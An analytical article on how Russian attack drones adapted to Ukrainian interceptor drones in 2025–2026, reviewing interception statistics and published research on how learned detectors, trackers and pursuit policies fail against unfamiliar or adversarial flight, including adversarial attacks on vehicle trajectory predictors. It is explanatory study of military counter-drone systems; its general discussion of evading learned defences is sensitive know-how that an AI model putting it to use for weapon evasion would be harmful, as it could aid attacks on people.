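In summer 2025 Beskrestnov reported that Shaheds had begun to make complex manoeuvres in flight, which he thought were meant to counter interceptor drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia once again finds way to evade Ukraine’s smartest defenses* (2025) quotes him as saying that Russia had long been preparing for this. A drone can make such manoeuvres at preset times, without needing to detect whether anything is behind it.

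Then Ukrainian soldiers began to find rear-facing cameras on the wreckage, along with extra antennas suited to sending video. Militarnyi's *New Cameras and Antennas Found on Downed Shaheds* lists several possible purposes, all guesses. The drone, or somebody watching the video, might use the cameras to time a dodge. The cameras might also record how fast interceptors attack and from how close. Such recordings would help Russia even if the drone never dodged, because video of the last seconds shows more than a list of which drones got through.

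On 30 April 2026 Beskrestnov wrote that Shaheds had started to manoeuvre when interceptors approached, possibly triggered by a camera (Ukrinform's *Shahed drones begin maneuvering when interceptor drones approach* (2026)). The Ukrainian outlet Obozrevatel added that the manoeuvring drones were ones that Russian operators control online. By then Russia was linking Shaheds into chains of radio relays, and The New Voice of Ukraine's *Moscow upgrades its attack drones with evasive maneuver capabilities* (2026) says that operators could steer them as far as Kyiv and Odesa. So a person watching a screen may have been steering the drones away from interceptors. A person's reactions vary more than a stored routine does, and a model trained on one operator's habits might do badly against another's.

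The national figures don't show that the manoeuvres reduced interception overall. The defence ministry's interception rate for all drones and missiles had risen from 80.2% in December 2025 to 89.9% in March 2026. In May, the month after Beskrestnov's post, Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones, and interception peaked at around 95%, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). This is weak evidence that the manoeuvres are harmless. Perhaps only a few drones used them, and Ukraine was adding interceptors and reorganising its crews at the same time, which could easily hide a loss of a few percentage points.

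Attack drones can also defeat interceptors by avoiding them. In September 2026 the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* reported that new radars could spot Ukrainian interceptors waiting along a planned route, and that operators then steered their drones around them. Soha's *UAV tầm xa Nga biết cách né tránh đòn phục kích*, a Vietnamese retelling, quotes a Russian analyst as saying that Ukraine would need far more interceptors to close the gaps. The claim comes from Russian military sources and includes no figures. If it is true, the drones that avoid interceptors this way are also missing from the footage that developers use for retraining.

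### Jet engines

The largest change in 2026 was speed. Russia launched about 450 drones flying at 240 to 500 km/h in June and about 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data seen by Reuters and reported in Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. Other Ukrainian counts for June are closer to 350. The propeller-driven Shahed reaches about 185 km/h, while its jet-powered successors, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, can reach 500 and 600 km/h respectively.

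Drone crews told Moskalenko (2026), in *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*, that Russia had switched to faster drones mainly because Ukraine had become so good at shooting down the slower ones. If they are right, this is adversarial adaptation. A Geran-5 costs an estimated $115,000, compared with as little as $30,000 for the older type, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* (2026). Russia also accepted fewer launches, with the total falling below 6,000 in June and below 5,000 in July.

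The Geran-5 differs from a Shahed in almost every feature that a trained detector might use. It has a tubular body like a small cruise missile's instead of a triangular wing, and it flies higher and faster. It is too fast for most interceptors to chase from behind, so they have to meet it head-on, which an engineer at a Ukrainian contractor called "a much harder problem to solve".

### How many drones got through

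Published interception figures count very different things. The largest, more than 33,000, comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *A record 33,000 enemy UAVs were destroyed by interceptor drones in March* (2026) and covers drones of every type, including small ones at the front. Euromaidan Press reported that Russia launched only 6,462 long-range attack drones in March. Even if interceptors had destroyed all of them, about 80% of the 33,000 would have been other types.

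The ministry also said the March total was twice February's, which implies about 16,500 for February. But Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top commander, credited interceptors with just over 1,500 drones in February, from 6,300 sorties. The ministry and Syrskyi must have been counting different things, and neither figure shows how many drones the interceptors went after and missed.

The analyst Dmytro Zhmailo, writing for Defence24, estimated that interceptor drones stopped about 10% of the jet-powered drones launched in August, or roughly 300 of 3,000. The General Staff reported that Ukraine shot down 66% of jet-powered drones in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), so about a third got past every defence.

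The share of jet-powered drones shot down by all defences rose from about 60% in August, according to Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat (UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*), to 66% in October. The 10% figure for August isn't comparable with October's 66% because it counts only kills by interceptor drones, while the October figure also includes those by fighter aircraft, helicopters, missiles, gun crews and jamming. On these estimates, other defences accounted for about five in six of the jet-powered drones shot down in August.

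The denominator of the 10% includes jets that no interceptor tried to reach, so the figure also doesn't measure how often interception attempts succeed. If crews had attempted 600 interceptions and succeeded in 300, their success rate would have been 50%, but the published figure would still be 10%.

The all-defences series has continued to improve. The September and December figures below come from President Zelensky and Mykhailo Drapatyi, the current commander-in-chief, as reported in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (2026). The November figure comes from the General Staff, as reported in UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

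| Period in 2026 | Share of jet-powered drones that all defences together stopped | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| July | about 40% | UA.News |
| August | about 60% | UA.News |
| September | about 55% | Kyiv Independent |
| October | 66% | UA.News |
| 22–28 November | 77.4% (871 of 1,126) | UNN |
| Early December | at least 80% | Kyiv Independent |

These numbers are uncertain because official launch counts differ. Zelensky said 2,730 jets were launched in September, while Ihnat said more than 3,500. The defence ministry counted 1,935 shot down, which is 71% of the first number and 55% of the second. The percentage Zelensky gave therefore fits Ihnat's launch count better than his own.

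The overall interception rate also depends on the mix of drones. In October Ukraine shot down 4,859 of 6,473 Shahed-type drones, or 75%. The rate was 89% for the older models and 66% for the jets, which implies that about 3,900 of the drones launched were jets. If jets had made up only a tenth of launches, with the same rate for each type, the overall rate would have been about 87%. Much of the drop from roughly 90% in the spring therefore came from Russia sending more jets, which Ukraine was worse at stopping.

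Ukraine also changed how it tracks drones in 2026. Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander, said that regional commands used to feel relieved when a Shahed flew through without hitting anything in their area, and that such drones could drop out of the statistics. The Air Force now counts how many Shaheds enter each region and how many leave, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026). In April, UNIAN reported that Yelizarov had also said 170 interceptor crews had not shot down a single Shahed in a year. Part of the spring's improvement may have come from better management of crews like these.

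### Behaviour, speed and the people flying

Russia almost certainly adapts its drones to the defence as a whole. It flew them higher when machine guns became effective, added rear-facing cameras once interceptors were hunting them, and switched to jet-powered drones after interceptors became good at stopping the propeller-driven ones. The evidence is poor on whether any of these changes worked by misleading a trained model.

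One difficulty is that human pilots flew most of the interceptors. According to Moskalenko, the operator usually finds the Shahed by eye and closes in from behind. A Shahed that escaped by swerving in April 2026 most likely escaped a human pilot. By June, systems such as the P1-SUN Long had made only a few dozen AI-assisted strikes. A month of bad weather could also lower the interception rate with no change in Russian tactics, because low cloud, fog and rain hide the target from the operator and strong wind makes the interceptor hard to control.

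Speed is an even bigger problem in interpreting the summer's figures. An interceptor flying at 300 km/h gains on a 185 km/h Shahed at 115 km/h, closing a 1-kilometre gap in about half a minute. If it chases a jet flying at 500 km/h, it falls behind at 200 km/h, and even perfect detection, tracking and guidance would not help it catch up. Defense News' *Ukraine races to field faster interceptors as Russia hammers its energy grid* (2026) reports that the jets outran the average interceptor by a wide margin, and that Ukraine had to rely on F-16s, scarce missiles and new AI-aimed gun turrets. One would expect a low interception rate for interceptor drones in August from the speeds alone.

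Speed can also make interception harder for a trained model. Suppose an interceptor's vision system locks on at 800 metres, about the maximum that SkyFall gives for its own. In a chase from behind at the speeds above, that leaves 25 seconds before impact. Head-on against the jet, the two aircraft close at 800 km/h, which leaves less than 4 seconds. The camera also films the drone's nose, while footage from earlier interceptions probably shows mostly tails. Each of these changes could make a network fail, and so could the Geran-5's new shape. But they all came with the extra speed, so a missed jet isn't enough to determine which one caused the failure.

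The later recovery is just as hard to attribute. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) considers it highly likely that Ukraine had reorganised its interceptor drones, but notes that Ukraine has not disclosed how it improved. Drapatyi credited F-16s with 40% of the jet-powered drones shot down. In early October the Air Force did not expect to have enough jet-powered interceptors before the end of November, so they are unlikely to explain much of October's 66%.

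Nearly all the figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to encourage its citizens and foreign donors, and does not want to tell Russia which tactics work. Russian claims deserve at least as much suspicion. Russian sources claimed that one ZALA Z-61 reconnaissance drone had evaded sixteen interceptors, and published a video as proof. Defence24 thought the video was probably compiled from footage of several drones on different occasions. Most of its clips stop just as the interceptor arrives, so some may show drones that were about to be hit.

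None of these accounts isolates the failure of a learned component. That would require an interceptor with a known trained part, a target that changed how it flew while its speed and appearance stayed much the same, and a log showing that the trained part lost or misjudged the target. The closest to a documented technical failure is a Ukrainian test in early July 2026, which Reuters reconstructed from the accounts of two people familiar with it. Several new interceptors became difficult to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and others crashed into fields and forests. This suggests a problem with high-speed flight, and Reuters does not mention a trained model.

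In spring 2026 the defence ministry also asked manufacturers for alternative homing systems that work in bad weather. The request suggests that existing systems struggled in those conditions, which is a different problem from attack drones changing how they fly to evade interception.

The absence of a documented case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because few learned interceptors had flown in combat and neither side has a reason to publish their failures. SkyFall and MaXon have announced successful strikes but not how many attempts they took. The companies' totals could have kept rising even if a new manoeuvre had halved the success rate.

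## Which assumptions about a target does a change in flight behaviour break?

Each stage of an interception depends on some regularity in how targets fly. Engineers had good reasons to rely on these regularities, because they held in most recorded flights. When one stops holding, the resulting error can spread, since each stage uses the output of the previous one. Combat reports seldom reveal which part of an interceptor failed when a drone got away, but experiments can test the parts separately, and for some parts simple physics gives the size of the error.

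### Detection: familiar angles and backgrounds

A drone's flight path determines much of what appears in the pictures a detection network receives. The drone's height affects whether the camera films it against sky, trees or open ground. Its direction of approach determines which side faces the camera, and its distance determines how many pixels it fills. Old footage contains only the combinations of background, angle and size that earlier flights produced. If the cameras stood on the ground and the drones flew well above the horizon, most of the footage shows a small shape on a plain sky, and a network can score well by learning to find such shapes.

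Dadboud and colleagues designed their tests to separate such changes. They filmed real drones from the ground at distances of 100 metres to 1.5 kilometres, produced matching scenes in a flight simulator, and marked whether sky, trees or ground lay behind each drone. The scores of the network that had trained only on a simulated winter sky, seen from the ground, varied widely with the view:

| Camera position and season | Sky behind the drone | Trees behind | Ground behind |
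|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground, winter | 67.1 | 0.2 | 54.7 |
| In the air, winter | 35.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| In the air, autumn | 81.0 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
| In the air, summer | 74.3 | 64.8 | 15.3 |

The effect of trees depended on the season. From the air, the network scored 0.0 in front of trees in winter but 64.8 in summer, perhaps because bare branches make a more confusing background than leaves. It also did better from the air against an autumn sky than in the view it had trained on. Rain did no harm when the simulated camera was on the ground, but from the air the network scored 26.1 in rain and 19.8 in snow, compared with 35.6 against a clear winter sky. An engineer who had tested each change separately would not have predicted these combined effects.

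The view from the air matters because the interceptor carries the camera that guides the last part of a chase. An interceptor flying above a low drone films it against the ground, and footage from ground cameras is poor training for that view.

The network's confidence scores also became less reliable when the simulated camera moved from the ground into the air. For drones against the sky, the average gap between confidence and the actual share of correct detections grew about eightfold. Downstream software often uses that confidence to decide whether to act. Dadboud and colleagues adapted the network using unlabelled pictures of drones in front of trees. This raised its score against trees from 0.2 to 10.7, but lowered its score against the sky from 67.1 to 62.1.

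Distance has a similar effect. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Visual Detection and Tracking using Deep Neural Networks* (Isaac-Medina, Organisciak and colleagues, 2021) compared four detection networks on three public collections of drone videos. The best score was 0.978 out of 1 on a collection in which the average drone filled 136 by 77 pixels, and 0.667 on one in which it filled only 34 by 23. The second collection also contained many birds, so size may not explain the whole drop. In the same study, a network trained only on infrared video scored up to 0.828 on ordinary video, which suggests that it had learned the drones' shape rather than their colour. Such a network should still detect a repainted drone, but the drone's outline changes when it approaches from an unfamiliar angle.

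### Classification by movement: typical tracks

A radar may track an object long before any camera can show its outline, and until then the object's movement is some of the best evidence of what it is. Birds circle and change direction, airliners hold a steady course, and a drone attacking a fixed target has little reason to wander. These differences are useful because an aircraft's purpose and physical limits restrict how it can fly. But the restrictions are loose, and a drone can often take a less typical path and still reach its target.

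In *DroneShield-AI*, an open design for a cheap counter-drone system, Bayizere (2026) built two classifiers of this kind and measured how well they worked in unfamiliar conditions. The behaviour classifier takes 30 seconds of a single drone's track and assigns a category such as delivery, surveillance or attack. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes the track step by step and keeps a running summary. The swarm classifier treats each drone in a group as a point linked to its neighbours and estimates what the group is doing together. Bayizere trained both on simulated flights.

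On new flights from the same simulator, the behaviour classifier was right 94.9% of the time. Bayizere's much simpler comparison method, which calculates eight summary statistics from each track, was right 89.9% of the time. The swarm classifier reached 98.5%, but a simple method with eleven statistics reached 99.5%. So the classifiers scored well mostly because the simulated categories were easy to tell apart.

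Bayizere then changed the simulated conditions in four ways, first one at a time and then in combination. Under the combined shift, the accuracy of both classifiers fell to between 0.60 and 0.62, where random guessing would give 0.25. The networks degraded less than the simple methods. When only the measurement noise increased, each network scored about 0.22 higher than its simple rival on a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1. Bayizere attributes this to the networks' use of the whole sequence, which lets them average out noise over many time steps in a way that a handful of summary statistics can't. Bayizere also warns that a network that degrades less than its rival is not necessarily robust.

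Nobody chose these shifts to defeat the classifiers, and Bayizere did not test drones that imitate harmless traffic. A deliberate opponent might therefore push the accuracy below 0.60. On the other hand, the result comes from one simulator, so it is not an estimate for any system in service. (The paper's abstract still gives 96.1% detection accuracy for the complete system. Bayizere's later notes say that nobody can measure such a figure yet, because no recordings exist in which all the sensors observed the same flights.)

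Two problems found during development show how assumptions about movement can enter a classifier unnoticed. The simulator's harmless aircraft at first flew perfectly straight and level, which Bayizere discovered by comparing them with 600 real aircraft tracks. A classifier trained on those flights could have learned to treat any wobble as suspicious. Bayizere corrected the simulator, but had no real hostile tracks with which to check the simulated hostile flights in the same way. The second problem was that the original inputs included each drone's distance and bearing from the protected site. Accuracy dropped to 0.689 when the site's layout changed, while a version whose inputs did not depend on the scale of the scene kept an accuracy of 0.899.

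A wrong category can delay a launch or send an interceptor after a bird. The next stage can also cause harm by misusing the category it receives. In an early version of Bayizere's system, three detectors all reported with high confidence that no drone was present, but the software that combined their reports counted that confidence as evidence for a drone. The fault, which Bayizere fixed, produced a threat score of 0.68 out of 1, high enough for a "critical" alert.

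Combining sensors is a common way to protect against one of them failing, but it depends on the sensors failing at different times. In Bayizere's simulation of this step, combining the three detectors improved the result very slightly when their errors were independent and made it worse when the errors were strongly correlated. A drone can cause correlated errors by changing how it flies. If it flies very low, a hill may hide it from the radar while the trees behind it make it hard to pick out on camera.

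### Prediction: steady motion

The simplest motion model assumes constant velocity, and its error is easy to derive. Suppose the target is at position p and moves with velocity v. After a time t, the model puts it at

p + vt

If the target in fact accelerates at a constant rate a, in any direction, its velocity grows from v to v + at. Its average velocity over the interval is v + ½at, so its true position is

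p + vt + ½at²

The difference between the two is the error of the prediction:

error = ½at²

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a peak acceleration of about 18 m/s² in laboratory flights by a quadrotor evader weighing some 40 grams. At that acceleration, a prediction that assumes constant velocity is wrong by 0.09 metres after 0.1 seconds and by 0.81 metres after 0.3 seconds. In the paper's simulations, the pursuer had to come within 0.1 metres to make a capture, and the error reaches that distance after little more than a tenth of a second. This is close to a worst case, because the evader would have to keep up its peak acceleration the whole time.

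Constant velocity is a very good assumption over short intervals. If a camera takes 30 frames a second, even a drone accelerating at 18 m/s² will be only 1 centimetre from its predicted position in the next frame. Video trackers can therefore use the assumption to match each detection in a new frame to a drone. Two of the three trackers that Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested do this with a Kalman filter, and the best of the three reached 98.7% on a standard measure of tracking accuracy. However, the tests used ordinary recordings of drones, not recordings of interceptions.

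Prediction error becomes a problem when the tracker stops receiving measurements. If the detector loses the drone for ten frames in front of some trees, the tracker must rely on its prediction for ten times as long, and the possible error becomes a hundred times as large, about 1 metre. The interceptor may then point its camera at the wrong part of the sky, making the drone harder to detect again.

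A large drone with a heavy charge cannot accelerate like a 40-gram quadrotor, but even a gentle manoeuvre matters when the interceptor has to predict further ahead, because the prediction error grows with the square of time. An acceleration of 2 m/s² sustained for 5 seconds produces an error of 25 metres. The length of the forecast is therefore the main problem during the approach, until hard acceleration takes over in the last moments of the chase.

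Engineers can set a Kalman filter to allow for larger departures from constant velocity. The filter then gives each new measurement more weight and follows a turn sooner. But it also follows the sensor's random errors more closely, so while the target flies steadily, its estimates are jumpier and less accurate than those of a filter tuned for steady targets.

A learned policy can depend on steady motion too, even if nobody wrote a motion model into it. In *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a policy trained on a realistic simulation of its own flight intercepted at least 30% more intruders, on average, than one trained on simplified physics. Every intruder flew at constant speed and stayed within the camera's view, which the paper notes does not represent an adversary.

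Sánchez Roncero and colleagues found something similar in a pursuer that had trained against more varied opponents. Over five flights, it headed more directly towards where the evader would be after 0.3 seconds at constant velocity than towards the evader's current position. In simulation, the pursuer made fewer captures without information about the evader's velocity. The researchers do not conclude that the network contains an explicit forecast. The pursuer also issued new commands 50 times a second, so it could correct its course long before 0.3 seconds had passed if the evader changed velocity.

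### Trackers with several motion models

Since the 1960s, engineers have built trackers that run several Kalman filters side by side, each with its own motion model, such as straight flight, a steady turn or a climb. The best-known version is the interacting multiple model estimator, which Henk Blom and Yaakov Bar-Shalom published in 1988.

Each model has a weight, which is the estimated probability that it describes the target's present motion. The tracker first adjusts the weights slightly to allow for the chance that the target has just switched to another kind of motion, and starts each filter from a blend of all the filters' latest estimates. Each filter then predicts the next measurement. When the measurement arrives, the tracker multiplies each model's weight by how probable that measurement was under the model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The final estimate is the weighted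 average of the filters' estimates.

Suppose a tracker has one model for straight flight, with a weight of 90%, and one for turning, with a weight of 10%. It assumes a 5% chance that the target switches from one kind of flight to the other between measurements, which moves the weights to 86% and 14%. If the target has begun to turn and the next measurement is ten times as probable under the turning model, that model's weight rises to 62%. If the following measurement favours turning just as strongly, the weight reaches 94%, so after two measurements the tracker is relying almost entirely on the right model.

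The remaining error depends on how closely the model matches the manoeuvre. If the target accelerates at 18 m/s² and the tracker's model assumes 15 m/s² in the same direction, only the missing 3 m/s² adds to the error. The error after 0.3 seconds falls from 0.81 metres to 0.135 metres, which is still more than the 0.1 metres needed for a capture in the laboratory's simulations.

Such a tracker makes weaker assumptions than steady flight, but one of its models must still be close to how the target moves. Adding models covers more manoeuvres, but the tracker then divides weight among similar models, and its estimates can get worse in ordinary flight. The tracker also needs a few measurements to recognise a change, which takes a fraction of a second with a camera but a few seconds with a radar that updates once a second. Until then, the error from the old model keeps growing.

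The fixed chance of a switch is the assumption that fits an opponent least. The standard design applies the same chance, 5% in the example, at every moment, however close the interceptor is. But a drone that responds to an approaching interceptor may fly straight for an hour and turn only when an interceptor is behind it, so a figure that is correct on average is far too low during the final approach. Engineers could make the chance of a switch depend on the distance between the two aircraft, but to set it well they would need recordings of how this opponent reacts.

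### Driving that misleads a trained predictor

A predictor trained on recorded tracks can replace hand-written motion models. It learns how the last few seconds of movement usually continue, including patterns that no engineer thought of. Self-driving cars use such predictors to anticipate other traffic, and several research groups have looked for ways of driving that mislead them. In these studies, another vehicle moves in a slightly unusual way, without anyone tampering with the car's sensors or software. This work is the closest published parallel to a drone that changes how it flies.

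Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) published the first study of this kind, *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. They took recorded trajectories and searched for changes, at most 1 metre from the original path, that would make the predictions as wrong as possible. Across three predictors and three collections of traffic recordings, these changes increased the average distance between predicted and actual positions by 167%. On one collection, changes of at most 20 centimetres still increased it by 86%. In one simulated case, a car driving straight ahead appeared to be changing lanes, and the self-driving car next to it braked hard.

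Under attack, the predictor that scored best on ordinary traffic had a higher error than a simpler one on two of the three datasets. The simpler predictor relied mainly on a vehicle's last two positions, so changes to earlier positions hardly affected it. About 90% of the altered trajectories that Zhang and colleagues made for one predictor also raised the error of another, so using an uncommon network offers only limited protection.

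*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) used a model of how vehicles move to keep the altered driving realistic, and still raised prediction errors by more than 50%. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) showed that realism matters a great deal. It repeated earlier methods on 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. The predictor, which forecasts the next 1.2 seconds, had an average error of 0.115 metres on the original turns. An attack that could shift the recorded positions freely raised this to about 4 metres, but the altered paths required average accelerations above 30 m/s² and turns with a radius of less than 5 centimetres, which no car can manage.

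When Schumann and colleagues allowed only driving that a real car could do, the error was 1.03 metres. It fell to 0.25 metres when they also required that the car could still complete its original turn. It was 0.58 metres when the attack aimed at the last predicted position instead of the average. These errors are still two to five times the normal one, but far smaller than those found with the earlier methods. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Zhang and colleagues' method, which takes its acceleration limits from the data, because this dataset included collisions with extreme values.

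The condition about completing the turn has a counterpart in air defence, where an attack drone also fails if it avoids an interceptor but can no longer reach its target. Experiments that leave out the drone's range and destination will therefore overstate what evasion can achieve.

A small average error doesn't guarantee safety, though. Schumann and colleagues also searched for ways a car could drive into a collision while the predictor still forecast the original, harmless turn. They succeeded in about 72% of cases, using manoeuvres a real car could perform. The observed path changed by only a few centimetres, and the forecasts looked as good as usual.

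In *DTP-Attack*, the most recent of these studies, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who knows nothing about the inside of the predictor and learns only whether an altered trajectory has misled it. Their attack raised average errors by a factor of 1.9 to 4.2. In 76% to 81% of cases, it made a vehicle appear to begin a manoeuvre that it was not making, but the success rate dropped to 41% for a predictor that also used a road map. Schumann and colleagues' objection applies to these figures too, because Li, Yan and colleagues changed only the past positions and measured the error against the recorded future, which the vehicle might not have followed after the altered start.

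Li and colleagues could also query the predictor 1,000 times for each traffic scene. A military opponent has no comparable access to an interceptor; it loses a drone in most failed attempts and seldom learns which part of the defence a successful attempt defeated. The results therefore show that trained predictors have weaknesses that physically possible movements can exploit, but they do not show how quickly an opponent could find an interceptor's weaknesses.

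The map helped because the other driver could not alter it. Drones don't follow lanes, but a drone's maximum acceleration, its remaining range and the locations of likely targets could limit a forecast in a similar way. More varied training data and smoothing of the tracks also helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Together, these two changes reduced the error under attack by 26% but increased the error in normal traffic by 11%.

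### Deployment: familiar routes

Small interceptors have a short range, so crews have to be in roughly the right place before a drone arrives. Past routes are a reasonable guide to that place, because attack drones have to get from their launch sites to a limited number of valuable targets, and enemy planners tend to reuse a route that worked. The assumption that they will do so affects the defence whether a trained model or an officer with a map chooses the positions.

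Routes matter again once a drone is in the air and an interceptor is flying to meet it, because the forecast has to cover minutes instead of fractions of a second and small differences in heading add up. An aircraft flying 1 degree off its predicted heading is about 17 metres from its predicted position after 1 kilometre and about 175 metres from it after 10. Knowledge of typical flights can reduce this error. In Bayizere's simulations, a trained predictor had a typical error of 92 metres after 30 seconds and 305 metres after two minutes, while the errors of simple physical extrapolation were about two and a half times as large. Presumably much of that advantage comes from patterns in the simulated flights and would shrink if real drones stopped following them.

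An error at this stage can make the later stages useless. If the target never comes within view of the interceptor's camera, even a good detection network cannot detect it. The Russian claim that operators now steer drones around waiting interceptors would therefore matter if true, because such a detour can keep a drone out of view without misleading any model.

A wrong guess about routes can let many more drones through. Suppose ten crews can each stop one drone per attack, and ten drones usually come, eight along a northern route and two along a southern one. With eight crews in the north and two in the south, the defence stops all ten. If five drones take each route, the same crews stop seven, because three of the northern crews have no target. If eight drones take the southern route and two the northern, the crews stop only four. Every interceptor that meets a drone still destroys it,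 so testing the interceptors would not reveal the cause.

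## What happens when a trained pursuer meets an opponent it did not train against?

An interceptor can still catch its target after its detector or predictor makes a large error, because later measurements may correct the error. Pursuit experiments measure whether the pursuer ultimately catches the evader. Researchers can also replace the evader with one the pursuer has never met while keeping the aircraft and surroundings the same, which is impossible with the combat figures from Ukraine.

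### A pursuer that rarely caught a hovering drone

The most direct evidence comes from *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026), which trained two simulated quadrotors against each other. The pursuer carried a rigid circular net and caught the evader when the evader's centre came close enough to the net. The evader tried to stay free for ten seconds. The drones were equally agile, because a lone pursuer cannot catch a faster evader. They flew in a closed box without obstacles, and each knew the other's exact position and velocity.

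Each drone had its own policy, a small neural network. The network received the drone's velocity and orientation, the opponent's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and the ground. It set the drone's total thrust and target rotation rate a hundred times a second.

The pursuer gained 10 points for a catch, lost 30 for crashing or leaving the arena, and lost a tiny amount at every step in proportion to its distance from the evader. The evader lost 10 points when caught and 30 for crashing, and gained points for its distance from the pursuer. Neither drone gained anything when the other crashed, because Gavin and colleagues wanted the drones to learn pursuit and evasion, not how to force each other into a wall. They also penalised the evader for flying near the walls, because without that penalty it quickly learned to stay there, where the pursuer tended not to follow.

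They then tested the pursuer against its learned opponent and two simpler evaders. One hovered in place, and the other followed a fixed rule that made it fly as if the pursuer and the walls repelled it. For comparison, two pursuers with fixed guidance rules chased the same three evaders. One used pure pursuit, which means flying straight at the evader's current position, and the other used a version of proportional navigation adapted to quadrotors. Each pairing ran for 10,000 episodes in a large arena (40 by 40 by 14 metres) and again in a small one (8 by 8 by 5 metres), with separately trained policies for each. These were the catch rates:

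| Arena and pursuer | Hovering evader | Evader with repulsion rule | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, learned pursuer | 20.7% | 34.0% | 66.5% |
| Large, pure pursuit | 100% | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Large, adapted proportional navigation | 97.5% | 68.8% | 49.2% |
| Small, learned pursuer | 90.7% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Small, pure pursuit | 96.4% | 19.5% | 58.3% |
| Small, adapted proportional navigation | 97.4% | 19.6% | 37.7% |

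In the large arena, the learned pursuer was the best of the three against the opponent it had trained with and by far the worst against a hovering drone. It seldom crashed while chasing the hovering drone, but it ran out of time in 74% of those episodes. Against the evader with the repulsion rule, it crashed in 42% of episodes.

Which pursuer is better therefore depends on the mix of targets. Against a mix of only hovering targets and targets that fly like the learned evader in the large arena, the learned pursuer would catch more than adapted proportional navigation only if more than about 82% of the targets flew like the learned evader.

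Training against a learned opponent does not always leave such a large gap. In the small arena, the learned pursuer caught the hovering drone in 90.7% of episodes, a little less often than the fixed rules did, and it beat both rules against the two moving evaders. With 10,000 episodes, each catch rate is accurate to about one percentage point, but only for the one trained network tested. A second training run in the same arena might have produced a pursuer with different weaknesses.

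The walls also make the fixed rules look worse than they might in open sky. Pure pursuit doesn't account for walls and crashed in 73.5% of its large-arena episodes against the learned evader. Outdoors, some of those chases would have continued, but the evader would also have had more room to escape.

### Overfitting to an opponent

Gavin and colleagues think the pursuer had overfitted to its opponent, learning to beat that particular evader rather than to pursue targets in general. The learned evader always tried to escape, so the pursuer had probably never trained against a stationary target. In the small arena, the walls restricted the evader's movement, so the pursuer probably met nearly stationary evaders more often.

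They also point out that the network has no memory. It can detect from its inputs that the evader is not moving at this instant, but not that the evader has been in the same place for five seconds, so it has to act as if the evader could flee at any moment.

The lack of memory can't be the whole explanation. Pure pursuit has no memory either, yet it caught the hovering drone every time, and the small-arena pursuer did well with the same kind of network. A result from Sánchez Roncero and colleagues suggests that practice matters more. Their best pursuer was relatively weak against a hovering evader, which shared one slot in the training schedule with evaders that flew circles and figures of eight. Success against the moving evaders could lower the priority of the whole slot, leaving less practice on the hovering one. When the researchers gave hovering its own slot, the pursuer caught hovering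 drones again, even though its network still had no memory.

During training, the two drones in Gavin and colleagues' experiment adapted to each other over several cycles. The pursuer improved first, because the evader also had to learn to keep away from the walls. The pursuer specialised in catching a predictable evader. Then the evader learned to dodge, and the pursuer's rewards collapsed until it found a new way to catch it. This resembles the endless cycling between spam filter and spammer that Dalvi and colleagues saw in their game.

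Here, however, both reward curves eventually levelled off. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the two policies were approaching a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. The results in the large arena are evidence against this, because the evader could have cut the pursuer's catch rate from 66.5% to 20.7% just by hovering, but it never learned to do so. Level curves show that each side has stopped improving against the other, but not that either is hard to beat.

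*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) reports that the drones sometimes crashed when an opponent flew erratically. It also reports that a drone that trains only against the latest version of its opponent tends to forget how to handle earlier ones. For this reason, Gavin and Bronz trained a team of pursuers against a stored collection of past opponents.

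A trained pursuer can sometimes catch an unfamiliar opponent. In three of Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' laboratory flights, a person steered the evader, which moved differently from any opponent in training, and the pursuer caught it every time. But that evader was probably an easier target, because it never flew faster than 1.8 metres per second, while the learned evaders reached about 3 or more.

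### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

Hovering exposed a weakness in the large-arena pursuer by chance. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) searched for such weaknesses deliberately in *Adversarial Policies*, an early study of simulated humanoid robots. Other researchers had already trained these robots to play games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues froze one robot's policy, which they call the victim, and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. The new opponent's policy is called an adversarial policy, and training it took less than 3% of the simulated time used to train the victim.

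In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial one won 86% of the time without standing up. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by replacing its position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then lost 78% of its games against a normal blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversarial blocker. So the adversarial blocker had been winning because of how its posture affected the runner's network.

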